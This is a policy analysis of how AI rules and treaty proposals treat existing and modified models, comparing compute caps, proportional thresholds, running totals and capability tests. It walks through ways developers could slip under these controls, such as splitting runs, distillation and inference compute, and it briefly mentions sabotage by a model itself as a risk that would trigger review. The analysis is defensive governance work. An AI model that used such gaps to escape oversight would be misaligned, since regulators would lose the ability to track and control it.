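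The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set fixed thresholds for modifications. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these models with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties that came with it.

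For a model that barely qualified, SB 1047's threshold was 30 percent of the original compute, close to the EU's one third. For a model the size of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have been 6 percent, while the EU's threshold would still be one third, or about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. As models grew, SB 1047 would have counted changes using a smaller share of the original compute as new models, while the EU's rule allows changes that use more compute.

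Below its threshold for modifications, SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause catastrophic harm. Developers of open-weight models objected strongly because they can't control what other people do with a published model. But if nobody is responsible for small modifications, a company could remove a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning and have no obligations under the modification rules.

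## How would an agreement limiting AI training treat models that already exist?

Europe and California let developers train models of any size if they meet certain duties. Some researchers want governments to agree to cap training instead. Many existing models would exceed the cap when it took effect, so the agreement would have to either exempt them or order their owners to shut them down.

The most detailed answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a draft text for an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24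 FLOP, 500 times less than Grok 4 took. People could keep using any model made before the agreement, however large, and could train it further in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs around a million dollars, so a run at the lower cap would cost roughly $100,000.

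### Why the draft spares old models

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each. They had published the weights of many of these, and Scher and colleagues concluded that nobody could feasibly stop people from using them. Large modifications are easier to stop because they take a lot of specialized chips. The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be in a declared facility with monitoring. A developer with only 16 of those chips would need about 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP.

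Arms treaties have often required countries to give up weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, which it listed by name. The 1991 START treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union each phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Deleting an AI model would be harder to verify than scrapping a warship, because inspectors can't confirm that no copies of the file remain.

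The exemption also gives countries a reason to join. Members could keep running today's models on supervised chips, while countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. When a public commenter asked why any superpower would accept such terms, a co-author gave this reason and added that the team had little expertise in treaty withdrawal.

A country that withdrew would have to show that it could no longer deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds, presumably including the old models. The exemption therefore depends on a country's membership as well as a model's age.

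### What counts as further training?

The draft defines post-training as any training after a model's pre-training, plus any training of a model made before the agreement. Without the second part, a lab could resume pre-training an old model and claim the 10^24 limit for new models, which is ten times the post-training limit.

| Model | Planned training (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
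| New | 5 × 10^23, from scratch | Needs approval |
| New | 2 × 10^24, from scratch | Banned |
| Old, any size | None | Can stay in use |
| Old, any size | 5 × 10^21 | Allowed without approval |
| Old, any size | 5 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Old, any size | 5 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Old, any size | Ten separate runs of 5 × 10^22 | Unclear |

The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

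Unlike the EU's guidelines, the draft sets the same cap for the original developer and a downstream modifier. Chips can do arithmetic with more or less precise numbers, and a developer might try to cut its total by converting many low-precision operations into fewer standard ones. The draft makes this difficult by counting either the number of operations performed or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

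Some of the results are odd. The owner of a small old model could add only 10^23 FLOP to it but could use ten times as much to train a replacement from scratch. The lower cap also covers post-training of new models, although the commentary describes it as a limit on old ones. A lab that pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP couldn't legally use another 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning, even though the total would be well under 10^24.

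### One run or the sum of all runs?

The cap applies to "any post-training run", which suggests that each run is counted separately. But the accompanying commentary describes the limits as covering the total operations used to train an AI. In the last row of the table, each run uses half the cap and all the runs together use five times the cap, so they would comply under the first reading but not the second.

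The approval process would catch some of this splitting. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Either side could refuse a third or fourth run on the same model, though the draft doesn't require them to consider earlier runs.

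Nobody has to report anything below 10^22 FLOP. A company could fine-tune an old model 50 times with 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time, a total of 4.5 × 10^23, without asking permission. This would take about eleven months on an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips. The agreement's general ban on activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence might cover such a plan, but applying it would require the kind of judgment call that a numerical cap is supposed to avoid.

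A cap on the total training added by successive modifications would work better for models with private weights, because one developer does all the training and can keep a log. The count would have to start when the agreement took effect, since the original training of many old models already exceeds any limit. For open-weight models, someone would have to track every company's modifications to a given copy. EPA and FEMA have struggled to add up successive changes even to buildings that stay in one place.

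### What happens to a model that goes over?

A house that crosses the 50 percent line can become legal again once its owner elevates it. The MIRI draft offers no similar way for a model to comply. A government that discovers a training run above the cap must report and stop it, and the run can resume only if the agreement's technical body approves.

The draft has no specific rule for the weights of a model that has finished training. The governing council could order more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. In an extreme case, it could recommend sabotage or military action against the facilities. No article requires anyone to delete the model, so the limit on training has to work before or during training.

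There is also a gap in the testing of old models. The technical body may require evaluations of models made through declared training or post-training within the limits, but not of an old model that nobody has trained further. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on an important test. This would not count as training because the weights don't change, so the model could become more dangerous without using any of its allowance.

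### Objections to the draft

Most of the early public criticism was about the numbers and the ban on research:

- One commenter warned that regulators would resist a line ten times lower than the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 100 times lower than California's for frontier models. An author replied that the team had focused on safety rather than on what was politically feasible.
- Another calculated that 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat the largest training run of the time, and suggested allowing about 64. An author replied that the two sides had different training runs in mind. On 16 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years.
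- A third suspected that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. No government could police training that small, since 16 chips would finish it in under two hours. The draft relies on a ban on research that makes training more efficient, so that the compute needed stops falling.
- Others argued that safety researchers need to experiment on more capable models than today's, which a halt would prevent. In the paper, the authors accept that a cautious developer *might* succeed by using AI to solve the safety problems, but they call this an irresponsible gamble.

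Existing models strengthen the reply about the 16 chips, because anyone who wants a better model and can download an existing one's weights can train it further without repeating the original training.

The exemption rests on a 2025 judgment that now looks outdated, which was that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. The paper also said that if a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained it. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. An agreement that took effect now would exempt models that are much more useful for research than those the exemption was written for.

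### What other proposals do with existing models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which development would need rigorous oversight, including audits of models and of developers' security. The outline has no separate rule for existing models. If "development" covers further training, an existing model would come under oversight the next time someone trained it, however small the change.

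Amodei's own proposals would protect old models less in one respect. In June 2026 he called for binding tests of frontier models, like those for cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A power to reverse a release could take a model off the market even if nobody had modified it, but it would work only for models with private weights.

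In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including government power to block risky training and a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

MIRI's cap would restrict further training of an old model and mostly leave its use unrestricted, while Amodei's waiting period would delay one use of a new model. The wait would not affect models that labs are already using for research. Amodei's proposals had drawn an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic by December, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

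OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. As Faisal describes it, the proposal doesn't address models that already exceed a limit when the labs adopt it.

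OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs use perplexity as the common measure for limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. Labs can measure it in old models as well as new ones, so a perplexity limit could apply to every model without a cutoff date. Negotiators might still exempt old models to get an agreement.

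### Should old models be exempt at all?

The argument for exempting existing open-weight models is that nobody could enforce a ban on them. Governments could ban private models by ordering a handful of companies to shut them down, so the argument for exempting those is mainly that an agreement needs the consent of the people it affects. Without an exemption, millions of customers would lose tools they rely on, and the companies would fight the agreement. Legislators exempted existing factories from new rules for similar reasons.

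One objection to the exemption is that it rewards whoever trained first. A lab with a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model could go on selling it, while a newcomer could use only 10^24 FLOP to train a competitor. MIRI's proposed halt might last for decades, so the lab would keep its advantage much longer than a frontier developer normally does. Newcomers could build on open-weight models, which would narrow the gap but not close it as long as the best models stayed private.

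The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for an unequal deal of this kind. It recognizes as nuclear powers only the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. It has 191 parties, so an agreement can attract nearly every country while favoring those that moved first. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing it, and North Korea signed and then withdrew. Scher and colleagues think that even one such failure would be unacceptable for superintelligence.

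MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it published its thresholds, which would give labs time to rush to finish large training runs before the deadline. Negotiators could discourage this by choosing a cutoff date that had already passed, as Congress did for tobacco products.

A cutoff date set before the agreement takes effect would work for private models, because governments could still order companies to withdraw them. It would do little about weights published between the two dates, because nobody could recall them. If negotiators exempted those weights for that reason, a lab that missed the cutoff could keep its model in use by publishing the weights, and the agreement would encourage the kind of release that is hardest to control.

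## Can the amount of added compute show that a model has changed enough?

MIRI's draft agreement and the EU's guidelines both measure a change to a model by the compute used to make the change. MIRI's limit is a fixed number of FLOP, while the EU's is a share of the original training compute. For the largest models, the two limits differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Three kinds of limit

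Let C be the compute that went into the original model and A the compute that goes into a change. An input-based trigger can take three forms:

1. With a fixed limit, the exemption ends if A > F, where F is the same for every model. MIRI's figure is 10^23 FLOP.
2. With a proportional limit, it ends if A ÷ C > s, where s is a share such as the EU's one third.
3. With a running total, it ends if A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ > L, where each A is one change in a series. L can be a fixed amount or a share of C.

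| Original training (FLOP) | Fixed limit of 10^23, as a share of the original | One-third limit (FLOP) | Ten changes of 5 percent each, added up (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 3.3% | 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 0.2% | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 0.02% | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

MIRI estimates that a change at the fixed limit costs roughly $100,000 for any model. At the same price per FLOP, a change at the one-third limit costs about $1 million for the smallest model in the table and $170 million for the largest. The one-third limit for the largest model is also higher than 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for counting a new model as a frontier model.

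A fixed limit is easier for downstream modifiers to apply, but it gets stricter as models grow. Few negotiators have faced this problem yet. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only MIRI's sets a numerical cap on post-training.

In the last column of the table, none of the ten changes crosses the one-third limit if it applies to each change separately. If the changes count together, the seventh brings the total to 35 percent and ends the exemption.

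The total has to leave out the original training, which would put many exempt models over a fixed limit from the start.

### Why compute is a convenient measure

Heim and Koessler list several advantages of training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, at least for a given training method. But they would use it only as a first filter and base the developer's obligations on closer tests.

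The arithmetic is simple. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the information company Thomson Reuters built its own model by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the longest stage, 128 Nvidia B200 chips ran for just under 12 days. Each chip can perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and the team estimated that the chips averaged 85 percent of that speed:

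128 chips × 1,021,968 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.85 = 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The stages took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP in total. The number of chips and the hours are easy to document, but the percentage of peak speed is an estimate. If the team had assumed 30 percent for every stage, the total would have been less than half as large.

A second method multiplies the number of active weights by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the two methods on 23 models. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

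An error of that size hardly matters for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten, but it can change the result for a modification near a one-third limit. The margin of error in the EU's guidelines can do the same.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check developers' figures against data centre records. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, to bill them. These records give an upper limit on the training compute. But some AI developers own their data centres, others could split the work between cloud companies, and about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe.

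These checks also work best for frontier training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips. Thomson Reuters never had more than 368 available.

### How much does further training improve a model?

The estimate that post-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute came partly from a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues. Post-training used very little compute then, and sometimes still did a year later. DeepSeek used 2.66 million chip-hours to pre-train its V3 model and 5,000, or 0.2 percent as many, to post-train it, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

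Reasoning models changed this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek trained R1 and an experimental version, R1-Zero, from the same base model as V3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of R1's total compute, which would be about 25 percent of the compute used before post-training.

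The two figures cover somewhat different work, but a regulator might have to choose between them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend counting further training toward a legal compute threshold only if it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, whether in one run or several. R1 could be above or below 15 percent, depending on the figure used.

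Pistillo and Villalobos based the 15 percent figure on a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model improves with more training. Under the law they used, 14.4 percent more compute cuts a model's prediction error by 2 percent, about the smallest improvement distinguishable from noise. They also wanted to avoid covering ordinary fine-tuning, since one popular website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

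But that law describes pre-training on general text, and training on carefully chosen problems can produce larger gains with less compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, extra training that took about 2 percent of the original compute raised a small model's score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning from 45 to 68 percent.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring the returns to reinforcement learning, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that was learning to solve math problems. Their results fit a curve that flattens out:

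gain = maximum gain × 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ A)^b)

Here A is the added compute, M is the amount that produces half of the maximum gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. If b is 1, then A = M gives 50 percent of the maximum gain, A = 3M gives 75 percent, and A = 9M gives 90 percent. A run of the same size can therefore greatly change a model that has had little reinforcement learning and barely change one that has had a lot.

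The maximum also depends on the method. When the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated maximum rose from 52 to 61 percent of problems solved. *DeepSearch* (2025) similarly found that a better way of searching for solutions could improve small models without a proportional increase in compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues studied the early, steeper part of the curve in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They trained chess models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights and tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute produced about the same gain in the share of puzzles solved, and the gain was larger for models with more pre-training. A math model with 1 billion weights showed a similar pattern.

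If this holds for frontier models, a proportional limit is too generous to them, because it gives the largest allowance to the best-trained models, which also gain the most from each tenfold increase. However, frontier models are far larger than those in the study, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

Shen and colleagues also found that developers with more total compute should use a larger share of it for reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. At 32 percent, reinforcement learning uses about 47 percent as much compute as everything before it, so it would exceed the one-third threshold.

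### A large change from a very small run

Thomson Reuters tested one open-weight model after different amounts of training. The full program of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP raised the model's average score across the company's tests from 73.0 to 78.5. Its score on a test of long legal tasks rose from 70.6 to 85.7, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

MIRI's cap would have ruled out this much further training. The EU's one-third limit would have applied only if Alibaba had used less than about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen3.5.

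Before the main program, the company ran a much smaller one to bring the model's values closer to its own. This took 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP, or 210 chip-hours. That is about 900 times less than the main program and 200 times less than MIRI's cap. But it had large effects:

| Test | Original Qwen3.5 | After the small program |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 |
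| Adversarial prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 |
| Long legal tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 |

The robustness tests check whether the model avoids relying on an overturned court decision even when a user pushes it to rely on one, and whether it notices that a question leaves out necessary facts. An operator who had approved the original model for legal work would want to know about the drop in robustness, but no compute trigger proposed so far would have caught it.

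A large amount of added compute is decent evidence that a model has changed, but a model may have changed even if little compute was added. Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5, at nearly six times the original compute, would cross any of these limits. But a limit low enough to catch the small Thomson Reuters run would also catch a great many harmless ones. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for AI-enabled attacks with that of common business and academic work, and concluded that simply tightening compute limits to block the attacks would disrupt much of the legitimate work.

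### What else does a FLOP count miss?

Pistillo and Villalobos identify three ways, apart from fine-tuning, to get a more capable model without a matching increase in training compute. They wrote about thresholds that determine whether a model is regulated at all, but the same gaps would affect a modification trigger.

| Technique | What the count misses | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and similar reuse | A student model learns from a teacher for up to about ten times less compute | Cover any student whose teacher is over the threshold, or make the threshold up to ten times lower |
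| Model expansion (adding new weights to a trained model) | The larger model needs 20 to 76 percent less compute than one trained from scratch | Lower the threshold to match the saving |
| Extra compute for each request | Spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount on an answer can match about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The tenfold figure for distillation is weakly supported. It rests partly on students with about a tenth as many weights as their teachers, which doesn't show that they reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute. In the paper's chart of distilled models, the best ones use 60 percent less compute than ordinary models of equal ability, a 2.5-fold reduction.

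The last repair, counting the compute used to run a model, would be the hardest to enforce. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as a 10^26 model if its developer spent a thousand times the usual compute on each answer. But a customer can ask an unchanged model the same question a thousand times and keep the best answer, and the developer may never know. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing rules with a training compute threshold imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

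A fixed limit also weakens over time, even if nobody tries to avoid it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes better algorithms as the most widely discussed threat to compute rules, because each year developers need less compute to reach the same ability. A limit that catches most important changes today could miss many in three years unless someone lowers it.

### Should teachers and experiments count?

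A regulator could try to close the distillation gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. It could add either of two amounts, which give very different results.

The teacher model uses compute while helping to train the student. Erben and colleagues would count this compute if the teacher's output is specific to that student, but not if the teacher produces a dataset that anyone could reuse. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. The amount is usually small. Thomson Reuters counted the chips that ran AI judges to grade its model's answers, and they came to about 6 percent of the total.

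The other method counts the compute used to train the teacher. If a company trains a small student on the answers of a teacher that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, this method gives the student a total of more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would treat a customer service bot that learned to be polite the same as a model that learned to find software flaws if both had the same teacher.

Neither amount measures what the student learned. It may be better to use a rule that doesn't depend on FLOP, such as ending a model's exemption if its developer trains it extensively on the output of a stronger model that isn't exempt. The developer would have to keep records of its training data, because it is hard to tell whether an AI wrote a dataset by looking at it.

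Counting the compute used in experiments would raise the totals much more. Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on the chips for its final training run, out of about $40 million for the whole project. The $40 million can't be converted into FLOP because it also covers staff, legal experts and engineering that the company can reuse, but experiments took a substantial part of it.

Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out compute from experiments that the developer discards, because these add to general knowledge and don't directly shape the final model. This makes sense for a modification trigger, since one lab might run ten experiments and another a thousand and end up with identical models, and there is no reason for only one of them to lose its exemption. To prevent a lab from relabeling a successful run as an experiment, regulators can check whether the run updated the weights of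 the model that people now use.

### Keeping a running total

In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued against counting post-training compute at all. They said the scaling laws covered only pre-training, fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute, and measuring every fine-tuned version would be extremely burdensome. The 1 percent figure is now out of date, and the newer studies of reinforcement learning weaken the claim about scaling laws. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Commission, which recommended counting all computation that directly updates the final model's weights.

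The burden is still a problem for downstream modifiers, but much less so for an original developer that logs its own training. Suppose a lab updates an exempt model every day, using 0.1 percent of the original compute each time. The total passes 15 percent on day 151 and one third on day 334. EPA has to decide which changes belong to the same project, but adding up the compute of every update avoids that decision.

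Developers also split models into branches and merge them again. Erben and colleagues would count the compute that merged models share only once, then add the compute unique to each. Suppose a lab adds 10 percent to an exempt model, makes two copies, and trains one with a further 10 percent and the other with a further 20 percent. The copies' totals are 20 and 30 percent, both below the one-third threshold. If the lab merges them, the total is 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 percent, which is above it.

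A running total of training compute is harder to keep when a model passes between companies. Chen and colleagues compared only Thomson Reuters' own training with the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP and concluded that their model was well below it. The approach that Erben and colleagues recommend would also count Alibaba's original training, but Chen and colleagues give no figure for it.

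A regulator could require developers to publish the total training compute with any weights they release, and require each modifier to add the compute it used before passing the model on. Honest companies could do this cheaply, but an anonymous modifier could delete the number.

The allowance for minor operations would also need to be smaller. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers needn't track these operations in detail if together they use less than 20 percent of total training compute. That is reasonable for telling whether a model took 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but under a modification trigger with a 15 percent limit, the whole change could go without detailed tracking.

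### Changes to the architecture

A regulator could also end the exemption when a developer changes a model's architecture, meaning the way its weights are arranged and connected. This would resemble the FAA's rule that a change to an airplane's general layout is automatically significant. Neither the EU's guidelines nor California's law has a separate test for architecture changes.

The best argument for one is that some structural changes make a model much more capable with little or no training. Erben and colleagues describe a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single model that sends each task to the most suitable part. They recommend counting only the largest model's compute, but admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. If one of the ten was exempt, the combined model might stay exempt under a FLOP count even though nine-tenths of it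 was new.

Model expansion is another example. If it saves 76 percent of the compute, each FLOP achieves as much as about four would without expansion, so a one-third limit would allow a change equivalent to more than the entire original training run.

A regulator could publish a list of structural changes that end the exemption, such as adding many weights, merging in another model, or adding a new kind of input such as video. The list could leave out compressing a model to run on cheaper chips. Regulators could check most of these changes from the model file, without relying on the developer's estimate of its compute.

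A new architecture doesn't always make much difference, though. The lung-scan program Fibresolve was not clearly better after its maker added a network with a different design. Thomson Reuters achieved all the gains in its legal model by retraining Qwen3.5's existing weights. A rule triggered by architectural changes would have ended the exemption for the lung program but not for the legal model.

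## Can measured capabilities decide when the exemption ends?

Added compute and a new architecture are only indirect evidence that a model behaves differently. A regulator could instead test the old and new versions and compare the results. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to measure how much a modified model's behavior differs from the original's. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, commissioned the study. The Commission isn't bound by it, and its guidelines use the one-third compute line.

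### Comparing two profiles

The first method gives each model a profile of its abilities. A companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), covers four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and a language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands.

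A model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. To test reasoning at level 3, testers leave out questions that demand more than level 3 of any other ability, so that a model doesn't fail because it lacks a different ability.

Suppose a lab updates an exempt model twice:

| Ability | Original | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
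| Comprehension and expression | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

If O₁ to O₄ are the original's levels and A₁ to A₄ are the altered model's, there are two simple ways to turn the differences into one number:

sum distance = |A₁ − O₁| + |A₂ − O₂| + |A₃ − O₃| + |A₄ − O₄|

maximum distance = the largest of those four differences

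The first update moves the model a sum distance of 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the second moves it another 0.7. These add up to the sum distance between the original and final models, 1.6. The maximum distances for the two updates are 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1, but the maximum distance between the original and final models is only 0.7.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the sum because it includes every ability and because successive changes add up if they move each ability in the same direction. Neither update alone would exceed a limit of 1.5, but the two together would. If the second update had undone the first, the distance from the original would be zero, so a regulator would have to measure from the original instead of adding up the steps.

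### Comparing answers one by one

Two models can have the same profile and still answer many questions differently. The second method compares their answers to multiple-choice questions, using a score called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement) that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For each question, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds the products. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. If only the models' final answers are available, it is the share of questions on which they choose the same option.

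Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If the models' average accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has k options:

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

A score of 1 means that the models always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than unrelated models would.

Suppose both versions of a model get 80 percent of a four-option test right. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 0.653. If they choose the same option on 90 percent of the questions, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.653) ÷ 0.347 = 0.71. If they agree on only 70 percent, CAPA is 0.13. Reporting only accuracy would hide this difference.

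Pacchiardi and colleagues still prefer profiles for the AI Act because the Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks, and profiles are better at predicting broad changes in performance. CAPA depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. A small set wouldn't represent the model's overall behavior, and a large enough set would be impractical.

They set no threshold for either method. They consider where to set it mostly a policy choice, and one that would benefit from data they didn't have on how many modified models would cross each possible threshold. Owners of old houses and power plants have fought over the threshold more than any other number.

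### Change against level

Both methods measure how far a model has changed from its baseline. A trigger could instead end the exemption once the model is dangerous enough, however little it has changed.

OpenAI uses a level test for its own safeguards. In September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

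Suppose one regulator ends the exemption at a sum distance of 1.0, and another ends it when an update pushes a model past a danger threshold like OpenAI's.

| Update to an exempt model | Sum distance | Over the danger line? | Change trigger | Level trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better at almost everything, but still poor at hacking | 1.6 | No, before or after | Exemption ends | Stays exempt |
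| Much better at hacking, otherwise about the same | 0.3 | Only after | Stays exempt | Exemption ends |
| Slightly better at hacking, which it already did very well | 0.1 | Yes, before and after | Stays exempt | Stays exempt |

The second row shows the most worrying failure of the change trigger. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that profiles wouldn't treat a model as new if it had improved only at a few specific tasks. That is reasonable for deciding whether other companies need new documentation, and they deliberately left aside the question of when a modified model starts to pose systemic risk. But if a regulator used a profile to end grandfathered status, a lab could keep the exemption after the kind of update the regulator would most want to examine.

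Comparing answers on hacking questions would be more likely to catch the second update. But CAPA doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, so a model that had become much worse at hacking would also get a low score.

In the third row, the model was already over the line when the rule took effect, so no update can make it cross. The lab could keep improving the model's hacking skills indefinitely without ending the exemption. The regulator could end the exemption for every model above the line, but then the exemption would depend on how dangerous a model is, and the lab would lose it without changing anything. Otherwise, the regulator needs a second limit on how much a model already above the line can improve in the dangerous field. The change control plan for the lung-scan program Fibresolve similarly combined a fixed limit with a limit on change.

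### When do developers retest an updated model?

AI companies have had to write triggers of this kind for their own safety policies, because a full set of dangerous-capability tests takes too long to run on every version of a model.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a round of tests every three months. In a later review of how well it had followed the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round three days late, and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. From October 2024, it ran a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined this as either of two things:

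1. The model's performance on automated tests in risky fields had improved as much as it would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic called this a fourfold rise in "effective compute."
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of the model had accumulated. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect.

The first condition was based on capability rather than inputs, because Anthropic measured the model's performance and only expressed the result in units of compute. A better algorithm could therefore trigger an assessment even if the lab used no extra chips. The baseline was the last fully assessed model, so small improvements added up. Three updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would together have multiplied it by 4.1. Aviation regulators count changes in much the same way.

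Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It covers every publicly released model and some that Anthropic uses only internally. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis in two situations:

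- It releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly.
- It finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself. It then has 30 days.

Neither condition specifies a number. The regular report limits how long a change can go without any analysis, but between reports the company now decides which changes are significant, as makers of medical devices do. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy and argued that the switch broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

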